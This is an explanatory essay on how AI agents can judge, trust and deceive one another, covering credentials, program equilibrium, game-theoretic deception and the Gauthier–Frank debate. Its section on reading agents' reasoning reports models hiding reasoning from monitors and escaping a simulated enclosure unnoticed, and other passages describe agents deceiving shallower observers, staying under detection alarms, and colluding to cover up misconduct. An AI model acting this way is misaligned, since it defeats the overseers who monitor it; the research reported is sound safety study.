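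Software makes it harder to set the right deposit. A human cheat can deceive only so many clients in a day, but an agent that runs in many copies could betray a hundred at once and gain 500 points against a single deposit. The deposit has to grow with the total at stake in all of the agent's open deals. AI has also made some old signals easy to produce. A long personal letter once showed that its writer had spent an hour on it, but an agent can write thousands of them.

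Even a signal that works shows only that honesty currently pays the supplier, which may still be entirely selfish.

### Identifiers for AI agents

Credentials can link an agent to a person or company that will still be there after the agent is gone. Chan and colleagues, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), distinguish two kinds. Identity binding verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions, without necessarily making the name public. Certification gives assurance about an agent's behaviour or properties. An agent ID would hold this and other information about a particular running copy of an agent. A client cheated by an AI agent can't sue the agent, but may be able to sue the company identified through its credential. Identity binding also makes it less useful for an agent to take a new name, since the record of its past conduct can follow the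 owner.

By 2026, engineers had several partial solutions for identifying agents. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that an agent's behaviour can't be used to identify it, because the same prompt may lead to different actions each time. Standards bodies have therefore mostly treated agents like other running software. One standard, SPIFFE, gives each agent a digital certificate with a unique name. A proposal called AIMS adds credentials that link the agent to its human or corporate owner and leave an audit trail. Other standards cover how agents identify themselves to one another and get permission to use tools.

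*Binding Agent ID* (2025) treats the program itself as the identity. The operator proves who they are with a biometric check, a blockchain stores the identity, and a cryptographic proof shows that the registered code is the code that ran, so an operator can't secretly substitute another program under a trusted name. But if the agent gets its decisions from a language model on someone else's servers, a proof about the agent's own code doesn't establish which model answered.

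| Credential | What a client learns if it is valid | What the client still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Software certificate, as in SPIFFE | Which registered agent is calling | Whether that agent is any good |
| Identity binding | Who stands behind the agent | Whether they would pay for damage |
| Proof of code, as in *Binding Agent ID* | Which program ran | What that program does in a new situation |
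| Certification | What an assessor found | How the agent behaves outside the assessment |

Most of these credentials establish who the agent is, which a client has to know before it can use a record or a label. Only certification addresses the agent's disposition directly, and it can be no more reliable than the test behind it.

### Programs that read each other

An agent that can read another agent's program can in principle work out what that agent will do. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that takes the other player's code as input and outputs a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by changing only their own.

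Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, illustrate this with CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In a single prisoner's dilemma, two CliqueBots get 3 points each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1 point, so neither player has a reason to switch. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, which it isn't for selfish players in the ordinary one-round game. Tennenholtz's result is much more general. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) explains that suitable programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself, just as threats of later punishment can in repeated games.

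CliqueBot is very fragile, because it would defect against a copy of itself with one extra blank line. DupocBot instead searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so no program can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch and colleagues, 2022) shows that two DupocBots cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though they seem to be stuck because each has to prove that the other will find a proof about the first. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Roughly, if a proof system can show that having a proof would make a statement true, then the statement has a proof. If the statement "both programs cooperate" had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate,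 which would make the statement true. By the theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and the programs find it.

By the same logic, two CupodBots defect against each other, although CupodBot looks like the more trusting program because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. If "both programs defect" had a short proof, both would find it and defect, so this statement has a proof too. Someone who relied on a first impression of either program's code would predict the wrong outcome. How DupocBot plays against CupodBot was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it in 2026.

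A program can also run the other program to see what it does. If both do this, each simulation starts another and the process never ends. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a solution in which each program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other and copies its move. If that probability is 5%, the chain stops after 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates, so all the others do too. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and the number of simulations grows very quickly.

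Strangers will seldom show each other all of their code, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that get only partial information about each other, for example that both come from the same family of models. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in simulated evolution. They see this partly as a danger, because if one AI agent is supposed to report another's misconduct, cooperating would mean covering it up.

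### Can language models read a stranger's code?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can judge a program by reading it. They gave twelve models the code for 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. To prevent the models from relying on names, they removed the comments and disguised the strategies' names. In the hardest version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with disguised strategy names and 84% with meaningless strings. Weaker models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning, and one small model improved from 40% to 80% on the original code. All the models were significantly worse at judging programs that make random choices.

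These were models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the question was also easier than the one a client needs answered. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both count as "cooperative", so a client can't learn from a correct answer whether the agent retaliates. The client also has to know that the code it reads is the code that will run. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's repeated games, each agent saw the program its opponent had used in the previous round, but the opponent could write a new one before the next.

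### Reading an agent's reasoning

The readable code of an agent built on a large language model may reveal very little, because the agent's choices depend mostly on billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read like a program. The next best source of information has been the text in which many models reason before they act. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, it is typical to have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning.

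This evidence is getting weaker. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind that report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

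Watching only an agent's actions is not a full substitute. In another of the institute's tests, models had to break out of a simulated enclosure while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64% of all runs. When it did try to leave the weakest enclosure, it escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

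Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models that predict text better after their initial training can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The researchers expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

The less often cheaters reveal their plans in their written reasoning, the less a client can conclude from finding nothing suspicious in a stranger's. Suppose that 5% of agents intend to cheat, and that honest agents never write anything suspicious. If four in five cheaters reveal their plans, a clean text lowers the probability that its author intends to cheat from 5% to 1%. If only one in five does, the probability falls only to 4%, and reading the text was hardly worth the trouble. A text that contains a plan to cheat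 is strong evidence in both cases.

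## Can an agent make others misjudge it?

Bob judges Alice by asking how each type of agent would have acted in her place. If Alice knows this, she can choose her actions to shape his conclusions. A cheat does this in a simple way when it hides its betrayals among honest accidents. An agent that can work out what an observer believes, and how each possible action would change that belief, can mislead even an observer who reasons correctly, perhaps without lying.

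### Depth of reasoning about others

An agent's depth of mentalising is the number of layers in its reasoning about others, as in "she thinks that I think that she is honest". *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) starts the count at −1, for an agent that reacts to events without modelling anyone.

| Depth | What the agent models | What it might do when bargaining |
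|---|---|---|
| −1 | Nobody | Raise its offer after a refusal |
| 0 | The aims of agents at depth −1 | Refuse low offers to obtain higher ones |
| 1 | What an agent at depth 0 believes about it | Act like a different type to get better treatment |
| 2 | What an agent at depth 1 thinks it believes | Expect the trick and turn it to its own advantage |

An agent cannot in general draw correct conclusions about another that reasons a level deeper. To add a depth-1 sender to its list of possible types, a receiver at depth 0 would have to describe how that sender simulates the receiver, including the receiver's beliefs and its list of types. The list would then have to contain a complete description of itself and of the agent that holds it. The receiver can avoid this problem by moving to depth 1, but it then has the same problem with senders at depth 2. More evidence doesn't help, because the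 sender's true type is not among those the receiver can consider.

### A generous first offer

Alon and colleagues used simulations of the ultimatum game to show how a deeper agent can use this advantage. A sender proposes how to split a sum of money, and a receiver accepts or refuses. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. In their version, the same two agents play twelve rounds, and in each round the sender can offer any number of tenths of one unit of money.

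The receiver is at depth 0 and considers three types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two are bargainers that start near zero, then raise their offers after a refusal and lower them after an acceptance. One bargainer insists on keeping at least a tenth of the money, and the other insists on half. The receiver does well against these senders. It can usually tell from the first offer whether it faces a bargainer, and if so, it refuses until the offers improve. It accepts whatever a random sender offers, because refusing would not change the next offer.

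A sender at depth 1 can simulate all of this reasoning. It wants the receiver to stop refusing, which the receiver does only if it thinks the sender makes offers at random. So the sender opens with a fairly generous offer, which a bargainer would almost never make, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver believes for all twelve rounds that the offers are random. On average, the sender keeps 40% more than the receiver expects when the sender's own minimum is a tenth, and 70% more when it is half.

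### How correct reasoning produces the error

The receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly. To simplify the game, suppose the receiver considers only two possible senders, a random sender and a bargainer, and thinks them equally likely. The random sender makes each of the eleven possible offers 9.1% of the time. Until the receiver refuses an offer, the bargainer offers nothing 98% of the time and makes each of the other ten offers 0.2% of the time. The real sender offers 0.4 in the first round and 0.1 in every later round.

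| Round | Offer | Probability if random | Probability if a bargainer | Posterior for "random" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 9.1% | 0.2% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9.1% | 0.2% | 99.95% |

Each further offer of 0.1 makes the receiver even more certain that the sender is random. A string of low offers doesn't count as evidence against this, because a random sender is as likely to produce that exact string as any other. Yet the receiver gets only 1.5 units in total, when a random sender would give 6 on average. A random sender would give that little about once in 180,000 games.

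Bob had the same problem when Alice decided by tossing a coin, which was not on his list of types. This sender, however, looked for the gap in the receiver's list and used it.

*ℵ-IPOMDP*, the journal version of the study (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), explains that the trick can work without a random sender on the list, as long as the list includes another type that the observer would treat better than the deceiver's true type. The paper counts a policy as deceptive if it earns the deceiver at least as much reward as any other, makes a false type look more probable than the true one, and leads a shallower observer to act against its own interest. By this standard, the receiver also deceives the bargainers when it refuses an offer just to raise the next one.

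### Noticing that the model has failed

The receiver can't work out what a sender that reasons more deeply is doing, but it can notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues compare the receiver to an ant colony that a parasite has entered by looking like an ant. The parasite gives itself away when it eats instead of working.

Their defence begins with the kind of test that would have shown Bob that Alice fitted none of his types. The receiver compares the real record of offers with records simulated for each type on its list. If a type's offers don't depend on earlier rounds, the receiver compares how often each offer occurred with how often that type should have made it. If they do, it compresses the real and simulated records with gzip, a common file-compression program. A record that repeats the same offer too often shrinks more than almost all the simulated ones.

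The receiver also simulates how much it would have earned from each type and checks whether its actual total falls within the normal range. In the simplified example, twelve random offers add up to 6 units on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the receiver sets its limits at the 10th and 90th percentiles, a sender that wants to pass as random has to give at least about 4.6 units, instead of 1.5.

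If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no type is left, the receiver concludes that it faces an opponent outside its model. It then stops acting on its beliefs about the sender and follows a fixed plan, which in the ultimatum game is to refuse every offer until the end. This leaves both agents with nothing, but a depth-1 sender can simulate the receiver's defence and foresee the refusals, which gives it a reason to make better offers.

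### How well the defence worked

With the defence in place, the deeper senders still posed as random, but they had to make larger and more varied offers. With one choice of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The senders eventually repeated themselves too often and set off the alarm, which ended the dealings. The sender that insisted on half the money dealt with the receiver only when the checks were loose, because stricter checks required offers that were not worth making.

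The receiver did not always earn more when the gap was smaller, and no setting was best against every sender. Depending on the settings and the sender, it earned anything from almost nothing to almost half a unit per round. Against the sender with the lower minimum, it earned less than half as much under some settings as it had without any defence. Strict settings also made the receiver mistake genuinely random senders for deceivers and refuse offers it should have accepted.

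The second test was a game in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. Chance selects one of two payoff tables. The column player doesn't know which, but in the cases described here the row player does. The row player chooses top or bottom while the column player chooses left, middle or right. The column player can't see its score until the end. The table shows how many points the row player wins from the column player.

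| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player expects the column player to choose at random, so it plays top in Game 1 and bottom in Game 2. A column player at depth 0 can infer the game from this choice and avoid losing anything by choosing middle in Game 1 or left in Game 2. A row player at depth 1 exploits this inference by opening with bottom in Game 1. The column player concludes that this is Game 2 and chooses left, and the row player wins 4 points. The average gap between the two players' rewards was 7 points.

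A column player at depth 2 sees through the bluff. It chooses the right-hand column and wins 2 points a round, while the depth-1 row player attributes these unexpected choices to random error. When Alon and colleagues gave the deceiving row player the defence, it noticed that the column player's choices did not look like those of a depth-0 player. It switched to the row with the best worst result, which in Game 1 is top, the row an honest player would choose. The column player then did best by choosing the middle column, and both scored zero.

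### Limits of the defence

A deeper agent that knows the defence can calculate exactly when the alarm will go off and stay just within the limits. The defence then restricts how much the agent can take but doesn't stop it from deceiving. The agent can also be generous until the last round and then betray its partner, when its partner can no longer punish it by refusing to deal. Alon and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

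The alarm also doesn't show why the model failed. The receiver may have met a deceiver, started with the wrong priors, seen an honest mistake or met a partner more generous than expected. In the simplified example, a genuinely random sender would fall outside the earnings limits 20% of the time in the last round alone, and the receiver also checks after every earlier round. Ending all cooperation is a harsh response to evidence this weak. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a measure of how well the behaviour fits the model.

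The simulated receiver also had an easier task than an agent among strangers would. It knew every simple type it might meet and how noisy their choices were, so a mismatch was much better evidence of a deeper opponent than it would be in practice.

### Seeing deceit where there is none

An agent can also reason too deeply about others. Suppose someone waves to a friend in the street and the friend doesn't wave back. The friend may not have seen them. A more elaborate explanation is that the friend saw them and ignored them, and a still more elaborate one is that the friend followed them there to ignore them. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce simulations of receivers that overestimate how sophisticated others are.

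In the twelve-round ultimatum game, a depth-2 receiver did well against depth-1 senders, because it recognised their generous opening as bait and could get better offers by pretending to be tougher than it was. Against a genuinely random sender, it needed five rounds on average to recognise that the sender was random. A depth-0 receiver needed only two, since it did not suspect that the randomness might be an act.

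The depth-2 receiver did much worse against simple bargainers. It expected any strategic sender to open with bait, so when a bargainer offered nothing, it concluded that the sender was random. It then accepted most of the low offers that followed. The bargainers would have raised their offers after a refusal, but the receiver saw no point in refusing, so it never got the evidence that would have corrected its mistake.

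Alon, Schulz and colleagues propose that paranoia may come from reasoning too strategically about simple behaviour, rather than from an inability to understand others. Their results support this only in part. The receiver's slowness to accept that a random sender is harmless resembles paranoia, but its most damaging mistake was to take a bargaining sender for a random one, which is not a belief in hidden malice. When the researchers made all the agents' choices much noisier, the depth-2 receiver attributed random offers to a well-meaning but erratic sender.

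Paranoia could also arise from the alarm, without deep reasoning. An agent whose limits are too narrow will find ordinary behaviour suspicious and treat harmless partners as deceivers, even if it has no theory of what they are trying to do. Both accounts rest on simulations, and neither study tested its account on patients.

Over-detection also occurs in lie-detection software. In the game Diplomacy, players negotiate agreements and often break them. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) found that a language model used to detect lies in these negotiations flagged many true messages as deceptive. A method that also calculated what each proposed deal was worth to the players was much more precise. What a speaker stands to gain gives a detector some evidence besides the wording.

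### Disguise in hidden-role games

In games such as Werewolf and Among Us, some players secretly work against the rest, who have to cooperate without knowing whom to trust. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces a game of this kind to test whether artificial agents can learn to disguise themselves. Four blue players try to rescue a general, which takes at least two of them. One red player tries to find and kill the general, and one green player only wants to harvest trees. Only the red player can see the other players' teams.

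The researchers trained some of the red players with a bonus for misleading others. For each action, a red player estimated

*ρ* = P(action, given that the player is red) / P(action, given what the observer believes about the player)

and received a bonus of −log *ρ*. By Bayes' rule, *ρ* is the factor by which the action changes the observer's probability that the player is red. If red players would take an action 10% of the time, and the observer would expect it from this player 40% of the time, *ρ* is 0.25. An observer that was 20% sure that the player is red would then be only 5% sure. The player gains nothing from misleading an observer that already knows its team, and it loses nothing by acting openly when nobody is watching.

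Blue players trained against ordinary opponents gave an average probability of 0.707 to other players' true roles. Against red players with the bonus, this fell to 0.617, below the 0.659 they could have got by ignoring behaviour and using only the number of players on each team. But each average comes from only four training runs, and the 95% confidence interval for 0.617 is about 0.54 to 0.70, so it is uncertain whether they did worse than simple counting.

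The disguise did little to help the red players win. On a scale from −10 for a loss to 10 for a win, their average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, and only at the end of training. Red players without the bonus did not learn to deceive, but green players did, even though they were neutral and had no bonus either. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red players were posing as green, which made blue players hostile to green players, who then had to hide their role to survive. If so, the disguise harmed the green players as well as the blue players it deceived.

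### Teaching a learner a bad habit

When an agent learns from its opponent's behaviour, the opponent has some control over what the agent learns. The computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm called this the "get taught and exploited" problem. Suppose one player hides on the left or the right, another looks in one of the two places, and the winner takes a point from the loser. The seeker looks wherever the hider has hidden most often. If the hider chooses left ten times, it loses at most 10 points and teaches the seeker to look left. If the next round is worth 50 points, the hider goes right and makes a net gain of at least 40 points.

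The seeker could protect itself by tossing a coin, which breaks even on average against any opponent, but then it would never gain from an opponent's real habit. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes a compromise in which a player tries to exploit an opponent's weaknesses while still guaranteeing itself, on average, at least what perfectly cautious play would earn. In some games an opponent can make moves that lose points even against cautious play, and the player can risk the points it gains from them without breaking the guarantee. Hide-and-seek has no such moves, so any departure from the coin toss puts the guarantee at risk, and the seeker has to choose between learning and safety.

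In large games such as no-limit poker, computers can only approximate perfectly cautious play. Jeary and Turrini therefore lower the guarantee, requiring only that the agent do no worse than its approximate strategy would in the worst case. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) points out that an agent acting on a learned model depends on what the model implies, even when it is wrong. Its method collects evidence in sequence, builds a deliberately conservative model from it, and checks the resulting strategy before the agent uses it.

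These guarantees are most useful when one side's gain is the other's loss. In the ultimatum game, a hostile sender can offer nothing in every round, so the receiver can't guarantee itself more than zero. A guarantee of zero doesn't protect the receiver from a sender that opens with generous offers. Learning to reason more deeply doesn't fully solve the problem either, because Alon and colleagues warn that an opponent who knows about the learning can manipulate that too.

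### Is deeper reasoning worth its cost?

If agents that reason more deeply can exploit those that reason less deeply, evolution might favour ever deeper reasoning. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, tested this with simulated agents at five levels of reasoning. A level-0 agent learns how often its opponent makes each choice. An agent at a higher level tries to work out which lower level its opponent is at and how that opponent learns. Agents at every combination of levels played 512 rounds of two games, hide-and-seek and a coordination game in which both players gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one.

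In hide-and-seek, the deeper player always came out ahead. For example, suppose a seeker always looks in whichever of two places the hider has used more, and tosses a coin when they are equal. The hider can always choose the place it has used less. It then wins every second round for certain and breaks even on the others, so it gains half a point per round on average. But in the simulations, the deeper player's advantage shrank as the difference in levels grew. A level-4 agent has more possibilities to rule out than a level-1 agent, so it predicts a simple opponent less accurately.

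Depth mattered much less in the coordination game. Two agents at level 0, or two at level 1, failed to coordinate, but most other pairs did well, and going beyond level 2 didn't help. Shallower agents weren't at a disadvantage, because their partners had no reason to mislead them. Level-1 agents with deeper partners did best.

Devaine and colleagues then let the levels compete over many generations, with more successful ones becoming more common.

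| Games played | Levels that survived |
|---|---|
| Only hide-and-seek | Level 4, the deepest available |
| Only the coordination game | About one third level 1 and two thirds level 2 |

With enough rounds per game, a mixture of levels 1 and 2 also survived in most populations that played both games. Level 0 always died out unless agents met for only a single round. These simulations did not penalize agents for the extra computation that deeper reasoning requires. An agent that is penalized for it would have even less reason to go beyond level 2, unless it deals mainly with opponents who gain from its losses.

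The results also suggest why the depth-2 receiver did so badly against simple bargainers. Devaine and colleagues' agents considered every lower level of reasoning, so they could still recognise a simple opponent, although they took longer to do so. The depth-2 receiver could model a sender as random or scheming, but not as a plain bargainer. A deep reasoner can avoid this mistake by continuing to consider simple explanations, but it then needs more evidence to choose between the possibilities.

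## What happens when an exploiter is taken for a friend?

An agent that mistakes an exploiter for a friend usually discovers the mistake only after it has suffered a loss. Whether the risk was worth taking depends on how likely the other agent was to behave well and on what the first agent stood to gain and lose.

### The trust threshold

Let an agent get *w* points if it declines to deal, *r* if it trusts the other agent and the other keeps faith, and *s* if the other betrays it. If good conduct has probability *g*, trusting yields *gr* + (1 − *g*)*s* on average. This is more than *w* when

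*g* > (*w* − *s*) / (*r* − *s*)

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. If declining earns the agent 1 point, honoured trust 3 and betrayed trust 0, the threshold is one third. If the agent loses 10 points when betrayed, the threshold rises to 11/13, or about 85%. The same formula, with values of 3, 4 and 0, gives the three quarters that a stag hunter needs.

An error in the agent's estimate of *g* does no harm if the estimate stays on the correct side of the threshold. If the estimate falls on the wrong side, the average loss is the distance between the true probability and the threshold, multiplied by *r* − *s*.

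| Payoff after a betrayal | True probability of good conduct | Agent's estimate | What the agent does | Average loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 90% | Trusts, correctly | 0 |
| 0 | 20% | 40% | Trusts, wrongly | 0.4 |
| −10 | 60% | 90% | Trusts, wrongly | 3.2 |
| −10 | 80% | 90% | Trusts, wrongly | 0.6 |
| −10 | 95% | 80% | Declines, wrongly | 1.35 |

An agent that mistakes a 60% reliable partner for a 90% reliable one loses nothing in the first game and 3.2 points in the game with the larger betrayal. It can lose points even if its estimates are right on average. If all partners are 80% reliable and its estimates are ten percentage points too high or too low equally often, it trusts the half that look 90% reliable. It loses 0.6 points on each of them and gains nothing from underestimating the rest.

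Exploiters also need less confidence in a partner than cooperators do before it is worth playing. Orbell (1994) notes that outside the laboratory people can often choose whether to play a prisoner's dilemma at all, and that the right choice can depend critically on what they expect of the other player. Take the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0) and suppose staying out is worth 2 points. A player who means to cooperate should play only if the partner is more than 67% likely to cooperate. A player who means to defect gets 5 points if the partner cooperates and 1 if not, so any chance above 25% is enough. If everybody thinks strangers cooperate half the time, only the exploiters will want to play. An agent should therefore not take a stranger's willingness to play as a sign of good faith.

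### Gauthier's argument for being a cooperator

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each needs the other's help with the harvest. Once the first farmer's corn is in, he has no selfish reason to return the favour. His neighbour foresees this and never offers help, so both lose their harvests. The neighbour would have helped a farmer with a visible habit of returning favours.

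The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which compares two dispositions. A "straightforward maximiser" does whatever benefits it most at the time, which makes it an exploiter. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with those it expects to cooperate and defects against the rest, so it is a reciprocator. If everybody could see everybody else's disposition, reciprocators would cooperate with one another and exploiters would find no victims.

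Real dispositions are only partly visible, and *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) sets out Gauthier's calculation for that case. Payoffs range from 1 for exploiting a cooperator to 0 for being exploited. Mutual cooperation yields *u*″, and if neither agent cooperates, each gets the smaller amount *u*′. In the tally, *c* is the share of reciprocators in the population, *p* is the chance that two reciprocators recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* is the chance that a reciprocator mistakes an exploiter for another reciprocator and cooperates.

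Anyone who neither cooperates nor exploits gets *u*′. A reciprocator gains *u*″ − *u*′ when it meets and recognises another reciprocator, and loses *u*′ when an exploiter fools it. Its average payoff is therefore

*u*′ + *cp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *c*)*qu*′

An exploiter gains 1 − *u*′ whenever it fools a reciprocator, so it gets

*u*′ + *cq*(1 − *u*′)

The reciprocator does better when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *c*)*u*′/[*c*(*u*″ − *u*′)]

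The first term compares what an exploiter gains from a successful deception with what a reciprocator gains from cooperation. The second reflects the damage exploiters do to reciprocators and grows as reciprocators become rarer. With *u*′ = 1/3 and *u*″ = 2/3, the expression simplifies to 2 + (1 − *c*)/*c*.

| Share of reciprocators | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
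| 75% | 2.33 |
| 90% | 2.11 |

In a population evenly divided between reciprocators and exploiters, if *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, the ratio of *p* to *q* is 4. Reciprocators then average 0.43 and exploiters 0.40. If exploiters learn to pass as reciprocators twice as often, *q* rises to 0.4 and the ratio drops to 2, so reciprocators average 0.40 and exploiters 0.47. Gauthier therefore argued that rational cooperators must develop their ability to detect other people's dispositions, because without it they would do better by exploiting others.

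The condition also implies a tipping point. With a ratio of 4, reciprocators must make up more than a third of the population to do better than exploiters. If agents copy whoever does best, reciprocators take over if they start above that share and die out if they start below it.

### Mimics and the cost of checking

Gauthier treats *q* as fixed in his calculation, but cooperators can lower it by looking more closely at strangers. The economist Robert Frank made this central to his account in *Passions within Reason* (1988). He argued that emotions such as guilt and sympathy help people keep their promises and leave outward signs that are hard to fake. Exploiters can mimic these signs well enough to pass a casual look, but not close scrutiny, which takes time and effort. Scrutiny isn't worth the effort when exploiters are rare, so they prosper and spread. Once they are common, cooperators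 scrutinise everyone, and exploiters can no longer find victims.

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, this process ends with about 80% cooperators, assuming that checking a partner lowers a player's payoff by 0.6 points and always reveals an exploiter. A cooperator that checks, and deals only with other cooperators, gets 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 points. One that doesn't check averages 3*c* points, where *c* is the proportion of cooperators, and this is also 2.4 when *c* is 80%. At 90%, checking isn't worthwhile, and exploiters average 4.6 points against the cooperators' 2.7, so the exploiters' share grows. At 70%, cooperators check and get 2.4 points, while exploiters can deal only with one another and get 1, so the cooperators' share grows.

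If the deduction for a check were only 0.3 points, the balance would be at 90%. A smaller deduction leaves fewer exploiters, but some remain as long as there is any deduction. Exploiters also lower the payoffs of agents they never cheat. At the balance, a cooperator that always checks avoids every betrayal but earns 2.4 points instead of 3. Exploiters that model what the observer is looking for can make matters worse, because even a check with a large deduction may fail against them.

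Even an agent that reads its partner correctly has to decide how generous to be. *Inferring to C or not to C* (Patra, Sengupta and colleagues, 2023) simulated players who inferred how often an opponent cooperated after cooperation and after defection. One version then cooperated at the same rates, another at somewhat lower rates and a third at somewhat higher rates. The less generous version could outperform more opposing strategies, but the more generous one did better when cooperation brought large benefits relative to its cost. Similarly, a larger *r* lowers the trust threshold.

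### Can people recognise a cooperator?

Frank tested the premise of his account with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. In groups of three, 99 students talked for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others in their group. Anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem cooperative. The students still predicted one another's choices more accurately than they would have by guessing.

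Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies. Participants' predictions of whether their partners would cooperate were no better than chance in the first study, which had the largest groups, but they were better in the other two. Sparks and colleagues then combined their results with those of Frank's team and two other groups, about 700 participants in total. The odds that a participant predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for partners who cooperated as for partners who defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). For example, if participants expected cooperation from 60% of the defectors, they expected it from 77% of the cooperators.

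This ability is real but probably too weak for Gauthier's argument. Frank's team paid $3 for exploiting a partner, $2 for mutual cooperation, $1 for mutual defection and nothing to a cooperator whose partner defected. These are the payoffs in Gauthier's example multiplied by three. In an evenly divided population, *p*/*q* would have to exceed 3 for his argument to work. In the example with 60% and 77%, a cooperator is only about 1.3 times as likely as a defector to pass. A stricter observer would do better, but with an odds ratio of 2.19 this figure cannot exceed 2.19. Two reciprocators also have to recognise each other, which lowers *p* further.

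The measured accuracy may understate how well people can predict. Sparks and colleagues left out players who openly said they would defect, even though their partners all predicted it correctly. People also usually know more about a business partner than they can learn in half an hour of conversation. But these participants knew what they were trying to predict. According to Sparks and colleagues, predictions seem to be less accurate when the game comes as a surprise or when the observer doesn't meet the player face to face.

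Participants also predicted cooperation too often, whereas those in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's video experiment were too pessimistic about strangers. Sparks and colleagues suggest that people may lean towards trust because one encounter with a defector does little harm compared with the value of a new cooperative partner. When betrayal would do little harm, it is sensible to set a lower threshold for trusting someone, but not to overestimate the probability that they will cooperate.

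### Objections to Gauthier

Many philosophers doubt Gauthier's argument even where dispositions are visible, partly because he compared only two dispositions. Peter Danielson proposed a third, the "reciprocal cooperator", which cooperates only with players that would cooperate if it cooperated and defect if it defected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson's programs for the reciprocal cooperator and Gauthier's constrained maximiser do equally well against themselves, each other and unconditional defectors. Against an agent that always cooperates, the constrained maximiser cooperates and gets 3 points with the earlier payoffs, while the reciprocal cooperator defects and gets 5. An agent known to cooperate unconditionally can therefore be exploited even by some agents that cooperate with others.

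*Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993) reviews a more basic problem. If Alice cooperates only when she expects Bob to, and Bob only when he expects Alice to, both may wait and neither cooperate. Defining a reciprocator as someone who cooperates with reciprocators would end the wait, but is circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested using a separate trait that both can recognise, such as a readiness to return cooperation when moving second, as Hume's second farmer would have to. The DupocBots described earlier avoid the wait, but only because they can read each other's code.

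Mintoff also finds it inconsistent that Gauthier treats the share of reciprocators as fixed when an agent chooses its disposition, but has players in the game itself take into account that others are choosing too. Franssen (1994) similarly argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to a single rational actor joining a population of people who simply follow rules. This seriously limits a theory of why rational people would cooperate with one another, but it matters less to a designer releasing one new agent into an existing market.

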